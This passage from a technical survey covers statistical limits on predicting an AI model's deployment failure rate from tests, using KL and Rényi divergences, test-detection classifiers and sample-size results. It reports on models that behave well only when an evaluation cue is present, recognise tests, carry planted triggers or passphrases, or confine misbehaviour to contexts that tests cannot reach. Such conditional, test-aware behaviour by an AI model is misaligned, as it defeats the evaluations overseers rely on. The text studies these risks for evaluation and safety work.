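The Rényi limit comes from work on engineering models. Engineers often need the probability of a rare event, such as a queue overflowing, but have only an approximate model of the system. *Robust bounds on risk-sensitive functionals via Rényi divergence* (Atar, Chowdhary and Dupuis, 2013) limits the true probability using the probability under the approximate model and the Rényi divergence between that model and the true one. Its inequality is the Hölder limit above, although the paper divides the divergence by an extra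 factor of α.

They argue that the standard inequality based on KL is not useful for rare events, and logarithms make the reason clear. The Rényi limit can be written as

ln p ≤ ((α − 1)/α) × (ln q + D_α).

Both sides of the Rényi inequality contain the logarithm of a probability, so if q shrinks exponentially as a system grows, and the divergence grows slowly enough, the limit on p shrinks exponentially too. The KL limit shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln(1/q), so it loses most of the information in a very small q.

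One example in the paper is Brownian motion, a continuous random path often used to model fluctuating quantities. A path that starts at 0 has a probability of 0.0000633 of exceeding 4 within one unit of time. Suppose the true path also drifts upwards at a rate of 0.1. The Rényi divergence of order α is then 0.005α, and the paper's formulas give a true probability of 0.0000941. The best Rényi limit, at an order of about 44, is 0.0000978, only 4% too high. The KL divergence is only 0.005 nats, but the KL limit is 0.0020, more than twenty times the true probability. The Rényi limit still holds if the drift varies with the path's position, as long as it never exceeds 0.1 in either direction, although there may then be no exact formula for the true probability.

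Atar and colleagues also limit the true probability from below, using the divergence in the opposite direction:

p ≥ q^(α/(α−1)) × e^(−D_α(Q||P)).

A developer could use this when a test does find failures. If the model fails in 1% of test interactions and the order-10 divergence from Q to P is 0.5 nats, the failure rate in deployment is at least 0.36%. The developer could not then dismiss the test failures as the result of unrealistic prompts.

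Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2019), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence*, choose the order by minimising the limit over all orders above 1. Their solution uses a family of distributions T_α, formed by multiplying each test probability by w^α and rescaling so that the total is 1. T_0 is the test distribution and T_1 is the deployment distribution. Values of α above 1 exaggerate the shift, giving more weight than T_1 does to whatever is more common in deployment than in testing.

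The best order is the α at which D(T_α||Q) = ln(1/q), and the resulting limit is

p ≤ e^(−D(T_α||P)).

For the hostility scores, T_α is a normal distribution with mean α and variance 1, and its KL divergence from the test distribution is α²/2. Setting this equal to 13.8 gives α ≈ 5.3. The divergence of T_α from the deployment distribution is (α − 1)²/2 ≈ 9.06, and e^(−9.06) is about 0.012%.

Some shifts have no such α. With the three kinds of prompt, raising α makes T_α approach a distribution that contains only attack prompts. These make up one in 1,000 test prompts, so D(T_α||Q) is at most ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9, well below the 13.8 needed. Infinite order is then the best choice, but it would not be for a more common failure. If q were 1%, order 4 would limit p to 6.4%, compared with 10% for the max-divergence, because attack prompts alone are too rare to account for all the failures.

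Dupuis and colleagues also show that changing the order cannot help if the KL divergence exceeds ln(1/q). Higher-order divergences are at least as large as the KL divergence, so q × e^(D_α) is always above 1 and every order gives only the trivial limit p ≤ 1. But a KL divergence below ln(1/q) does not guarantee a good limit.

The main application is to small changes in a model's parameters. A standard statistical inequality limits the relative change in a rare event's probability q, but the limit grows as 1/√q, which is 1,000 when q is one in a million. The order-2 limit above has the same weakness. Optimising over the order gives a limit that grows no faster than ln(1/q), which is 13.8 for the same event, provided that the log-probabilities of individual outcomes change at a bounded rate with the parameters.

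### The smallest shift that breaks a claim

The developer can also use the KL inequality in reverse. They choose an unacceptable failure rate and calculate the smallest divergence that could produce it, instead of assuming a divergence and calculating the highest possible failure rate.

In the running example, 100,000 clean trials limit q to 0.00003. Suppose that the developer wants to claim that p is below 0.001. Putting p = 0.001 and q = 0.00003 into the left side of the KL inequality gives

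0.001 × ln 33.3 + 0.999 × ln(0.999/0.99997) ≈ 0.0035 − 0.0010 = 0.0025 nats.

If q is at its upper limit, the smallest shift that can break the claim is 0.0025 nats. This shift makes every failing pair about 33 times as likely and leaves the relative frequencies of the non-failing pairs unchanged. It would be hard to notice. Even an observer who knew both distributions, failures included, would need about 1,200 interactions on average to reach odds of 20 to 1 that they came from deployment.

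Other claims can be even more fragile. A divergence of about 0.00005 nats could raise the failure rate to 0.0001, while raising it to 0.01 would take at least 0.048 nats. The change in prompt shares has a KL divergence of 0.056 nats, so the KL limit alone would allow a failure rate of 0.011. But the largest density ratio for that change is 10, which limits the failure rate to 0.0003. A shift that exceeds the breaking point is therefore not necessarily dangerous, and the developer may be able to defend the claim with a Rényi divergence of higher order.

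Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, develop this backwards calculation for any numerical cost, such as a prediction error or a waiting time. They define a system's stability as the smallest KL divergence that raises its average cost to a chosen threshold. In the notation used here, with R for the cost and y for the threshold,

stability = the maximum over λ of { λy − ln E_Q[e^(λR)] }.

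The shift that attains this minimum divergence multiplies the probability of each outcome by e^(λR), where R is the loss, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1, so outcomes with higher losses become more common. When the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, this gives the two-valued density ratio that attains the KL limit. In the running example, e^λ is about 33.

They work backwards because people can usually say how much loss they would tolerate but have little idea what KL divergence to expect. They compare their method to an argument from the debate over smoking and lung cancer. Researchers could not rule out every hidden cause, but they could calculate that a hidden cause would have to be implausibly strong to explain the data. The comparison is limited because an epidemiologist can judge whether a hormone could plausibly have such a strong effect, whereas few people could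 say whether 0.0025 nats is a plausible difference between a test and real use.

For yes-or-no failures, stability depends only on q and the threshold, so it ranks models in the same order as their test failure rates. It adds more information when losses vary in size. Suppose two systems both have an average loss of 1, but one has exponentially distributed losses and the other's follow a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which has a heavier tail. By the formulas of Namkoong and colleagues, raising the average loss to 2 takes a shift of 0.31 nats for the exponential system but only 0.15 for the other, because the heavier tail contains more high-loss outcomes that a shift can make more likely.

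Their estimator replaces Q with the observed costs. If every observed cost is zero, no reweighting can raise the average, so the estimated stability is infinite, which is falsely reassuring. Using the upper limit on q, as in the calculation above, avoids this problem.

### When the worst score matters

A failure rate counts failures without regard to severity. Some evaluations instead give each input a risk score that measures how close the model comes to failing, and estimate the highest score that will occur in deployment. If deployment has N inputs, the highest score is usually near the one-in-N score, which is the score that one input in N exceeds.

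Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, prove that a small KL divergence does not control this quantity. In Proposition 5, they show that for any KL target, however small, any score gap, however large, and every sufficiently large N, they can construct a test distribution and a deployment distribution that meet the target but whose one-in-N scores differ by at least that gap. The Wasserstein distance between the two score distributions also meets the target.

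In the construction, test scores follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, so the one-in-N score is ln N. In deployment, a fraction 2/N of the inputs come from the same distribution shifted up by ln N + G, where G is the desired gap. At least two inputs in N then score above ln N + G, so the one-in-N score in deployment is also above that level. The KL divergence is at most (3/N) × ln(1 + 2e^G) and the Wasserstein distance is at most 2(ln N + G)/N, so both approach zero as N grows.

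With N = 1,000,000 and G = 5, the one-in-a-million score is 13.8 in testing and 19.5 in deployment. The KL divergence is less than 0.00002 nats and the Wasserstein distance is less than 0.00004. Only about two inputs in a million come from the new component, so they barely affect a measure that averages over all inputs. But a deployment with a million inputs has an 86% chance of containing at least one of them.

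This is consistent with the KL limit, because the rate of extreme inputs remains tiny, and the proposition concerns how extreme they are. Raising the order from 1 to 2 would not have revealed the problem, because the order-2 divergence in this example is also small, at about 0.0006. The order-10 divergence is 4.2 and the max-divergence is 5.7. For a fixed gap, the divergence at any fixed finite order approaches zero as N grows, but the max-divergence stays near ln(1 + 2e^G).

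The distributions in the proof change with N, so the proof does not show that any one pair of distributions has an unlimited gap. Schwarzer and Niekum also note that the proof does not rule out a very conservative forecast or imply that every forecasting method fails at a given deployment size.

Their remedy is a limit on the ratio of tail probabilities. Suppose that, for every score t above some level, the share of deployment inputs that score above t is at most ρ times the share of test inputs that do. Then the one-in-N score in deployment is no higher than the one-in-ρN score in testing, provided that the test score lies above that level. In the example, ρ is about 298, and the one-in-298-million test score is 19.5, which matches the one-in-a-million deployment score. A developer who forecasts the worst score by extrapolating from the highest test scores would therefore extrapolate to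 ρN inputs instead of N. This corrects for the shift, but the actual worst score could still exceed the forecast by chance or because the extrapolation is poor.

If a failure means scoring above some threshold in this range, the same assumption gives p ≤ ρq. This has the same form as the max-divergence limit but requires a weaker assumption, because ρ has to bound the probability ratio only for events of the form "scores above t", whereas e^(D_∞) has to bound it for every event. An attack that became 1,000 times as common in deployment would raise the max-divergence to at least 6.9 nats, but it would not raise ρ if the model always handled it safely and gave it a low score. The developer still has to justify a value of ρ for scores higher than any in the test, which requires an assumption about the shape of the tail.

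## Contexts that the evaluation never reaches

The limits in the previous section apply only if the divergence is finite. This requires absolute continuity, meaning that everything that occurs in deployment had some chance of occurring in the test. If some deployment contexts had zero probability in the test, a limit on p requires other information about them.

### When the density ratio does not exist

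Let N be the set of contexts that have probability zero in testing, and let s = P(N) be their share of deployment. The spoken prompts from the earlier example form such a set, with s = 0.001. The density ratio is undefined on N, so the KL divergence and all Rényi divergences of order above 1 are infinite for any s > 0, however small.

An infinite divergence does not reveal whether the missing contexts make up 0.1% of deployment or 90%. A developer who knows s can recover a limit by treating the two parts of deployment separately:

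p ≤ s + P(failures outside N).

In the running example, 100,000 clean trials limit q to 0.00003. If no density ratio outside N exceeds 10, the second term is at most 0.0003, and adding 0.001 for the spoken prompts gives a limit on p of 0.0013. Rényi divergences of order below 1 can stay finite even when deployment includes contexts that the evaluation never reaches, so they can also limit p. If 99.9% of deployment prompts come from the test distribution and 0.1% are spoken, the divergence of order 1/2 is −ln 0.999 ≈ 0.001, and with q = 0 the data-processing inequality gives p ≤ 0.001.

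Anyone with access to traffic can count spoken prompts. Nobody can count the contexts in N if nobody knows what sets them apart.

Under a strict reading, a fixed benchmark fails this condition almost completely. A list of 520 prompts gives positive probability to only 520 contexts, and nearly every real prompt is missing from the list, so s is close to 1. Developers avoid this conclusion by assuming that the way people wrote the list amounts to a random draw from some wider distribution of prompts.

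A tiny test probability causes almost the same problem as a probability of zero. Suppose spoken prompts had a test probability of one in a trillion. They would add only 0.021 nats to the KL divergence, but the max-divergence would be at least 20.7 nats. A test of 100,000 trials would almost certainly include no spoken prompts. A small KL divergence therefore does not show that the test covered every part of deployment.

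### Two models with the same test record

The case against relying on clean tests alone needs three premises:

- The tester sees only context–response pairs drawn from Q.
- Contexts in N make up a share s of deployment and never occur under Q.
- Nothing else that the tester knows ties the model's behaviour in N to its behaviour elsewhere.

A model that never fails and a model that behaves identically outside N but fails in some fraction of N both pass every test, however large. The second model's deployment failure rate can be anything from 0 to s. If the tester also cannot put an upper bound on s, any number of clean trials is compatible with any p.

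Liu makes this argument for agents in *Behavior-Only Deployment Certification Requires Bridge Assumptions*. Agents act over many steps and respond to the whole history of an episode. The unsafe agent copies the safe one on every history that the evaluator can reach and fails on some that the evaluator can't. The two agents therefore produce any given test transcript with the same probability.

Analysing the transcripts more cleverly does not help. *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (2026) considers any procedure that examines n test inputs and responses and guesses whether someone has tampered with the system. If the responses of the original and tampered systems differ by an average total variation of ε per test input, the procedure's probability of reporting tampering differs between the two systems by at most nε. When ε is zero, a powerful language model is therefore no better at detecting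 the tampering than a list of banned words.

*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a small simulation of two models, one robust and one that behaved well only when it saw a contextual cue. The cue was always present in the evaluation but sometimes absent in deployment. Over 100,000 evaluation episodes, the robust model failed 0.009% of the time and the conditional model 0.008%. In deployment, the rates were 0.024% and 48.381%. The simulation shows, as it was designed to, that such a pair is possible, but it provides no evidence about how often training produces one.

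If the evaluator reaches the bad set with a small probability ε per episode, detection becomes possible but takes on the order of 1/ε episodes, as Liu proves. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the constant as ln(1/η), so the evaluator needs ln(1/η)/ε queries to reduce the chance of missing the set to η. With η = 5% this is about 3/ε, which is the rule of three again. A test of 100,000 trials has only a 9.5% chance of visiting a set that has a one-in-a-million probability per trial.

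Srivastava also derives a minimum error for any estimate of deployment risk based on such a test. Suppose the one-in-a-million set makes up half of deployment, and the model could either always fail or never fail on it. After 100,000 trials, the expected error is at least 11 percentage points in the worse of the two cases. Kaur examines the same problem in terms of the number of trials. 100,000 trials without a failure can halve the odds that a model fails at a given rate rather than at half that rate, but only if the higher rate is above about 0.000014.

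These results assume that the evaluator draws contexts at random. The mathematics is less discouraging when a red-teamer chooses them. Srivastava hides the bad set by choosing it at random, so each query hits it with probability ε whatever the earlier answers were. But a randomly chosen set is on average just as rare in deployment, and the guaranteed error falls to roughly ε/4. To make the set common in deployment but still hard for a red-teamer to find, the proof adds a secret key that the deployment environment has and the evaluator lacks. A model with a hidden passphrase fits that description. Srivastava's everyday example, a self-driving car tested almost entirely without snow, does not, because a tester can think to test the car in snow.

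### Premises that could close the gap

In Liu's account, behavioural tests help with debugging and estimate risk under the distribution they sample. To certify a deployment, they also need what Liu calls a bridge assumption. Liu names three kinds in the abstract: expanding the set of histories the test reaches, restricting the structure of the agent, and adding trusted evidence that does not come from behaviour.

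Expanding the test works well when someone has noticed the gap. If the developer runs 3,000 spoken prompts without a failure, the rule of three limits the failure rate on spoken prompts to 0.001. Spoken prompts make up 0.001 of deployment, so they now add at most 0.000001 to the limit on p instead of 0.001. However, the developer has to report the new contexts separately, because a combined score can hide differences between contexts. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) compares two models. One always has some property in test-like contexts and never has it in deployment-like ones, while the other has it half the time in both. Both models score 50% on an equal mixture of the two kinds of context.

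Evidence from inside the model can also help, but the requirements are demanding. Srivastava analyses a probe, a classifier that uses the model's internal activity to detect whether a hidden trigger is active. If the probe's true-positive and true-negative rates sum to 1.9, his formula guarantees that about 1.2 million samples are enough to estimate deployment risk to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. The evaluator also needs samples from deployment and a probe with known error rates, and one percentage point is far too coarse for a target such as 0.0001.

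A structural restriction would make the model unable to tell testing from deployment. In *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) proves that the gap between a model's behaviour in the two settings is bounded by how much information its decision-making representations contain about which setting it is in. If they contained none, the model could not act on the difference.

Santos-Grueiro tested this premise by training open models so that probes could no longer detect the setting from a chosen layer. The models had three planted faults: agreeing with a user's scientific errors when the user had a certain persona, writing insecure code after a trigger, and leaking memorised private data in a privileged context. The training could suppress all three without a measurable loss of usefulness. For agreement with errors, the fault and the probe's success both fell sharply at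 the same time. For insecure code, the fault disappeared while the probe could still detect the setting, and in some replications faults returned as the training pressure increased. The insecure-code result means that good behaviour after this training does not confirm the premise. Santos-Grueiro likewise treats a failed probe as evidence only about that class of probe.

To support a claim of a small failure rate in deployment, the model's representations would have to be distributed almost identically in testing and deployment. If a response depends only on the model's representation, its probability can differ between the two settings by at most the total variation between their distributions of representations. If that total variation is below 0.0001, the best possible classifier, shown equal numbers of representations from each setting, identifies the setting correctly no more than 50.005%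 of the time. Confirming this limit for a single classifier that was only guessing would take about 270 million labelled examples.

### How far benchmarks lie from ordinary traffic

Kaur tried to measure this gap in the comparison, described earlier, of AdvBench and HarmBench with real queries. The queries were opening messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Kaur used two similarity measures, one based on characteristic words and phrases and the other on a neural network's numerical summary of meaning. The benchmark prompts scored 0.18 and 0.19 against one another, but only 0.057 and 0.055 against the real queries.

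Two further distance measures confirmed that the benchmarks and the traffic were separate. By these measures, the two benchmarks were about as far from each other (0.014 to 0.022) as from the traffic (0.014 to 0.020). Kaur infers that the benchmarks do not jointly locate a deployment distribution, which seems right. The distances also seem to be a poor measure of danger, since two lists of harmful requests are about as far apart as a list of harmful requests and a sample of mostly ordinary ones.

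The comparison covers ordinary use and does not bound the distance to real attack traffic. Kaur considers a corpus of real attacks a higher priority than larger benchmarks. The sample also contains only opening messages, so it leaves out the later parts of long conversations. The limits on p require density ratios, so a similarity of 0.055 cannot be used in them.

### A detector of tests puts a floor under the divergence

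A classifier that recognises tests gives a lower bound on the divergence between P and Q, and a better classifier gives a higher bound. The classifier labels each interaction "flagged" or "not flagged". By the data-processing inequality, the divergence between the distributions of these labels under P and Q is never more than the divergence between P and Q themselves.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, ran such a classifier at OpenAI. They gave complete records of GPT-5.2's interactions to separate calls of the same model and asked whether each record came from ordinary use or an evaluation. The detector flagged 99.99% of about 10,000 records from tests of scheming, meaning covert pursuit of goals that the developer did not intend. It flagged 5.38% of about 300,000 production records. Taking the unflagged share first, the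 KL divergence is therefore at least

0.9462 × ln(0.9462/0.0001) + 0.0538 × ln(0.0538/0.9999) ≈ 8.66 − 0.16 = 8.5 nats.

The figure of 0.0001 depends on about one test record that the detector missed. For one event in 10,000 trials, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 0.00047, which lowers the minimum to 7.0 nats. By comparison, the change in the shares of routine, long-document and attack prompts had a KL divergence of 0.056 nats.

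Suppose the developer's 100,000 clean trials were as recognisable as these scheming tests. For each order, the table shows the lowest divergence consistent with the cautious figure and the lowest limit on p that the previous section's inequalities could then give.

| Order | Minimum divergence (nats) | Lowest possible limit on p |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (KL) | 7.0 | 73% |
| 2 | 7.5 | 24% |
| 10 | 7.6 | 7.9% |
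| ∞ (max-divergence) | 7.6 | 6.0% |

Even in the best case, the limit is 0.06, which is 200 times the 0.0003 that a largest ratio of 10 would allow. Using the max-divergence to show that p is below 0.0001 would take at least 60 million clean trials. The true divergences may be much higher than these minimums, or infinite.

These results do not mean that the model fails in 6% of real use. The detector's reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious formatting cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. The production sample also excluded coding-agent traffic and use through the developer interface, so the detector may partly have been distinguishing between kinds of task. If the model's behaviour did not depend on format, the developer could remove format from both sets of records and compare the rest, and the divergence might be much smaller.

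The same measurements suggest that the model may not ignore such cues. Automated monitors read its written reasoning and found explicit awareness of being evaluated in 26.8% of the scheming tests, against 0.018% of production records. Reasoning about the oversight process, which Williams and colleagues call metagaming, appeared in 61.9% of the scheming tests and 0.12% of production records. On a scale from 0 to 100, the monitors rated the average influence of metagaming on the model's decisions at 50.5 in the scheming tests and 0.08 in production. These ratings come from another model's reading of the reasoning, so they are weaker evidence than seeing the model's behaviour change after removing the cue.

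### Simulated deployment

Building tests from real conversations can make the tests less recognisable. Williams and colleagues took past ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the model under test write the next response. The detector flagged 5.12% of these simulated records, close to the 5.38% it flagged in production.

The corresponding minimum for the KL divergence is 0.00007 nats. The data-processing inequality gives only a lower bound, so the divergence itself could be larger. A detector that flagged a random 5% of everything would also give nearly equal rates for any two distributions. This detector had to separate tests from ordinary use, rather than simulated records from real ones. Many of the users it flagged in production were informally trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork, and a simulation built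 from real conversations contains such users too.

If 0.1% of deployment consisted of contexts that the simulation could not produce, the KL divergence would be infinite, but the flagged share would change by at most 0.1 percentage points. The observed difference of 0.26 points is larger than that, and about four times its standard error if the records are independent.

The simulation left out conversations with file attachments for technical reasons, and so did the production sample. A model released to users who attach files would therefore encounter contexts that had zero probability in the simulation, and the comparison of flagged shares could not have revealed this gap.

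A more searching comparison uses a classifier to tell the real record from the simulated one. Williams and colleagues did this for coding agents, with a language model imitating the responses of software tools. Given one real and one simulated continuation of the same task, the classifier mistook the simulated one for real 11.6% of the time when the imitator had no extra help. The figure rose to 49.5%, where 50% is chance, when the imitator had the original record, the matching version of the code, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. The team had improved the imitator and the classifier in turn over eight rounds, so the classifier was a serious test. A better classifier might still tell the two apart, however, and total variation depends on the best possible one. Separately, a forecast from simulated ChatGPT deployment was 21 times too low for one kind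 of misbehaviour, largely because the simulated environment did not match the real one.

### Why tests of dangerous acts must differ from the real case

A test of whether a model would cause serious damage has to prevent that damage, while a useful deployment has to give the model some power to affect the world. Deployment therefore differs from the test in at least one respect, and a model that could perceive the difference might behave well when its actions could do no harm and badly when they could. It would not need to recognise deployment reliably, because it could limit its misbehaviour to contexts that no safe test could have produced. Those contexts have probability zero under Q by construction.

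Williams and colleagues ran into this problem with their coding agents. Rebuilding the exact state of every outside system can be infeasible, but letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harms the test is meant to predict.

The argument is limited because consequences can differ between a test and deployment without the context differing, as with the file-managing assistant that deleted a folder. A test can include the contexts that matter if the evidence of danger can be copied without the danger. The need for safety still makes realistic tests hard to build, and how hard depends on what the model can notice and check. Tool results copied from an earlier model's run work best when the new model follows much the same path, and less well when it looks somewhere unexpected or when its developer plans to give it powers that no earlier model had.

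A developer might instead try to measure whether the model can tell a test from deployment. But an untrusted model could hide this ability. And if the experiment compares a test with a simulated deployment, both settings are safe, so the model might recognise both as tests and still behave differently in a real deployment.

Human experts could take the model's place and work in both a test environment and one with real access to computing clusters and the internet. They would then try to tell which was which, helped by a classifier trained on their labelled records. If they failed, a model of roughly expert ability might fail too. This inference is weaker for a model that can pick up clues in text that people miss, especially if it uses those clues to decide where to look next.

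*Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* surveys remedies that act on the model instead, such as limiting what it learns about evaluations during training or suppressing its awareness of them. The developer must then show that the awareness is gone, which was the difficulty with Santos-Grueiro's probes.

A larger deployment is likely to reach more contexts that the evaluation missed. Suppose one context in 100 million contains unmistakable evidence that the consequences are real. A deployment with a billion exchanges would include about ten such contexts, but a team that examined 10,000 exchanges from the same distribution would have a 0.01% chance of seeing any.

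## Estimating the divergences from samples

The limits on p require an upper limit on the divergence. If the developer underestimates the divergence, the calculated limit on p will be too low, and the true failure rate may exceed it. Suppose the developer in the running example has the 100,000 test prompts and a log of 100,000 deployment prompts, all drawn independently. The developer cannot get a finite upper limit on the divergence from these samples by any method without also assuming something about the two distributions.

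### Why no assumption-free upper limit exists

Suppose a procedure calculates a number U from the samples and guarantees, for every possible P and Q, that the divergence is at most U with probability at least 95%. Take any P and Q, even identical ones, and mix into deployment a tiny share ε of contexts that have probability zero in testing:

P′ = (1 − ε)P + εR,

where R is any distribution over the new contexts. D(P′||Q) is infinite, so U must be infinite at least 95% of the time when the log comes from P′. But a log of m prompts from P′ contains none of the new contexts with probability (1 − ε)^m, which is at least 1 − mε, and such a log has the same distribution as a log from P. On logs from P, the procedure must therefore also return infinity with probability at least 0.95 − mε. This holds for every ε, however small, so the probability is at least 0.95.

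A procedure with this guarantee is useless because it nearly always returns infinity, even when P and Q are the same. This holds for the KL divergence and for the Rényi divergence of every order above 1.

Assuming absolute continuity does not help much, because a test probability can be positive but far too small to measure. Bu, Zou and colleagues (2016), in *Estimation of KL Divergence*, prove that the worst-case mean squared error of any KL estimator is infinite, even with only two categories. In their example, half of deployment falls in a category whose test share is either 1/(2s) or e^(−s). If s is 10 million, the larger share is one in 20 million, so a sample of 100,000 test prompts would miss the category at least 99.5% of the time. The KL divergence is 7.7 nats with the larger share and about 5 million nats with the smaller.

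Rényi divergences of order below 1 stay finite when deployment includes a few new contexts, but samples alone cannot give an upper bound on them either. Suppose there are 10 trillion equally likely prompts. In one case, P and Q are identical. In the other, a random half of the prompts occurs only in testing and the other half only in deployment. In both cases, 100,000 samples from each distribution would contain no repeated prompt about 99.8% of the time, and without repeats we cannot tell the cases apart. Yet every divergence is zero in the first case and infinite in the second.

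### Lower limits stop at ln N

Samples can support a lower limit on the divergence, such as the 7.0 nats that the test detector implied. But McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove that no assumption-free lower limit on KL from N samples of Q can reliably exceed ln N, even if P is known exactly.

The proof replaces Q with a mixture that contains a little of P:

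Q̃ = (1 − 1/N)Q + (1/N)P.

Let Q̃ be the mixture that draws from Q with probability 1 − 1/N and from P with probability 1/N. No outcome is more than N times as likely under P as under Q̃, so D(P||Q̃) is at most ln N. Suppose a procedure uses N draws from the second distribution to compute a lower bound on the divergence, and the bound is wrong with probability at most δ. Given N draws from Q̃, it can return more than ln N with probability at most δ. For N ≥ 2, all N draws come from the Q part with probability (1 − 1/N)^N, which is at least 1/4, and they then have the same distribution as N draws from Q. So, given N draws from Q itself, the procedure can return more than ln N with probability at most 4δ.

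For N = 100,000, the guaranteed lower limit cannot exceed ln N, or about 11.5 nats, so it could be the same whether the true divergence is 12 nats or 1,000. The same proof applies to every Rényi order, because bounding the density ratio by N also limits the max-divergence, the largest of the Rényi divergences, to ln N. Ozair, Lynch and colleagues (2019) restate the result in *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* for the case where only samples of both distributions are available.

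This ceiling matters little to the developer, because in the running example the KL limit no longer constrains p once the divergence reaches ln(1/0.00003), or 10.4 nats. The developer can therefore sometimes use samples to prove that the limit is worthless, but never that it is safe to use.

### How many samples a known density ratio requires

If the exact density ratio w is known for every outcome, as when two models assign known probabilities to the same response, the KL divergence is fairly easy to estimate from deployment samples because it is the average of ln w. In the example where the mean hostility score rises from 0 to 1, ln w has a variance of 1 in deployment, so 100 logged prompts give a standard error of 0.1 nats. Rényi divergences of higher order can still be hard to estimate, because they require the average of a power of w, and a few very large values can account for most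 of that average.

*The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) shows that estimating an average over P by weighting samples from Q takes about e^(D(P||Q)) samples. Outcomes typical of P are about e^D times rarer under Q, so a smaller sample will probably miss them. When the log density ratio ln w varies little around its mean, the threshold is sharp on a logarithmic scale, and the estimate goes from unreliable to reliable as the sample size rises from somewhat below e^D to somewhat above it.

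The average E_Q[w^α] comes mostly from outcomes typical of T_α, the distribution defined earlier by multiplying each test probability by w^α and rescaling. Estimating it therefore takes about e^(D(T_α||Q)) test samples, which is e^(α²/2) for the hostility scores. The developer could instead estimate the same quantity by averaging w^(α−1) over deployment samples, which takes about e^((α−1)²/2) samples for these scores.

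| Order | E_Q[w^α] | Test samples needed | Deployment samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.7 | about 7 | about 2 |
| 5 | 22,000 | about 270,000 | about 3,000 |
| 10 | 3.5 × 10^19 | about 5 × 10^21 | about 4 × 10^17 |

These are thresholds rather than recommended sample sizes, and by Chatterjee and Diaconis's theorem they are uncertain by a factor of roughly e^α in either direction. At order 2, for example, reducing the standard error of the average to 10% takes about 5,400 test samples. The thresholds still differ between orders by far more than this uncertainty. An order of about 5.3, which gave the lowest limit on p for this shift, would take about a million test samples.

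Order 10 needs so many samples because it depends on scores of around 10, while the highest of 100,000 test scores is usually about 4.4. With that many test samples, the estimated divergence of order 10 would typically be about 3 nats, when the true value is 5. If q is one in a million, using 3 nats in the Rényi limit gives a maximum failure rate of 0.006%. This is too low, because the failure rate under this shift could be as high as 0.0087%, the worst case calculated earlier.

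*Beyond exponential tilting* (Li, Reimann and colleagues, 2026) compares the exponential rule with a variance-based analysis for events that become rarer as the noise in a system shrinks. Both give the same growth rates for the required sample size.

### Warning signs and error bars

Analysts often judge whether such an average has converged by estimating its variance from the same samples. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that this check is unsound. For any tolerance, there is a sample size by which the check will very probably pass, whatever the distributions, even though the number of samples needed can be arbitrarily large. Their bound on the sample size at which the check passes is about 10^303 for a tolerance of 0.1, so the theorem shows only a flaw in principle, but they also give a small example in which the estimated error is misleading. They expect checks based on an estimated KL divergence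 to have the same problem.

They suggest checking what share of the total comes from the largest single weight. At order 10 in the hostility example, the largest of 100,000 scores would on average supply more than half of the total, a clear warning. But the check can miss a problem. Suppose a test has a billion equally likely contexts, and one of them makes up about half of deployment. A sample of 100,000 would almost certainly miss that context, every observed ratio would be about 1/2, and no weight would stand out. An analyst who knew the exact ratios could notice that they average about 1/2 instead of 1, but one who knew them only up to a constant factor could not.

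The variance of the estimate of E_Q[w^α] depends on E_Q[w^(2α)], so it is finite only if the divergence of order 2α is finite. An error bar on the order-2 divergence therefore depends on the order-4 divergence, an error bar on that depends on the order-8 divergence, and so on.

The earlier example, where scores have variance 1 in testing and 1.5 in deployment, already has this problem at order 2. Its order-2 divergence is small, but its order-4 divergence is infinite, so the order-2 estimate has infinite variance. The standard error computed from any finite sample would be finite but meaningless. The estimate can still converge despite its infinite variance, and Sanz-Alonso (2016) points out in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* that the error can be small with overwhelming probability. But the developer has no standard way to tell how far the estimate is from the true value.

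### Counting categories

A developer who does not know the density ratios has to estimate them too. The simplest method sorts prompts into categories, counts each category in the deployment log and the test sample, and puts the observed shares into the formula. If a category appears in the log but not in the test sample, the estimate is infinite. For example, if attacks are expected to make up one in 1,000 test prompts, a sample of 1,000 will contain none about 37% of the time.

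The usual fix for zero counts is to add a constant to every count. Mourtada (2026), in *Estimation of discrete distributions in relative entropy*, discusses the oldest version, Laplace's rule of adding one. Suppose there are three kinds of prompt and a test of 1,000 prompts contains no attacks. Laplace's rule gives an estimated test share for attacks of 1/1,003, and adding a half instead gives about half that. If attacks are 1% of deployment, the estimated density ratio of deployment to test for attacks is about 10 or about 20, depending only on the constant.

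The rule has a good guarantee for estimating the test distribution itself. For d categories and n samples, the expected KL divergence from the true distribution to the estimated one is at most d/n, which is 0.00003 nats for three categories and 100,000 test prompts. But this divergence weights each category by its test share, so it hardly penalises errors in categories that are rare in testing, even if they are common in deployment.

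To estimate D(P||Q) itself over k categories, Bu and colleagues assume that no density ratio exceeds a known number f. Adding a constant to each count then requires many more than k deployment samples and many more than kf test samples. Approximating the logarithm with polynomials for rare categories reduces both requirements by a factor of ln k. *Minimax Rate-Optimal Estimation of Divergences between Discrete Distributions* (2016) independently reaches the same rates and proves that with fewer samples, the worst-case error of every method stays above some fixed level. With a million categories and a largest ratio of 100, kf/ln k is about 7 million test prompts, ignoring constant factors. Treating every distinct text as a category is infeasible, since a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10^94 prompts of 20 words.

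The effect of the order α is clearest when Q is uniform over the k categories and the developer knows this. Then D_α(P||Q) = ln k − H_α(P), where H_α(P) is the Rényi entropy of the deployment distribution, so estimating the divergence means estimating this entropy. *Tight Sample Bounds for Rényi and Min-Entropy Estimation* (Adibi and Krysta, 2026) gives the number of deployment samples needed for a fixed accuracy. The last column applies its formulas to a million categories, with constant factors set to 1.

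| Order | Growth in samples | One million categories |
|---|---|---|
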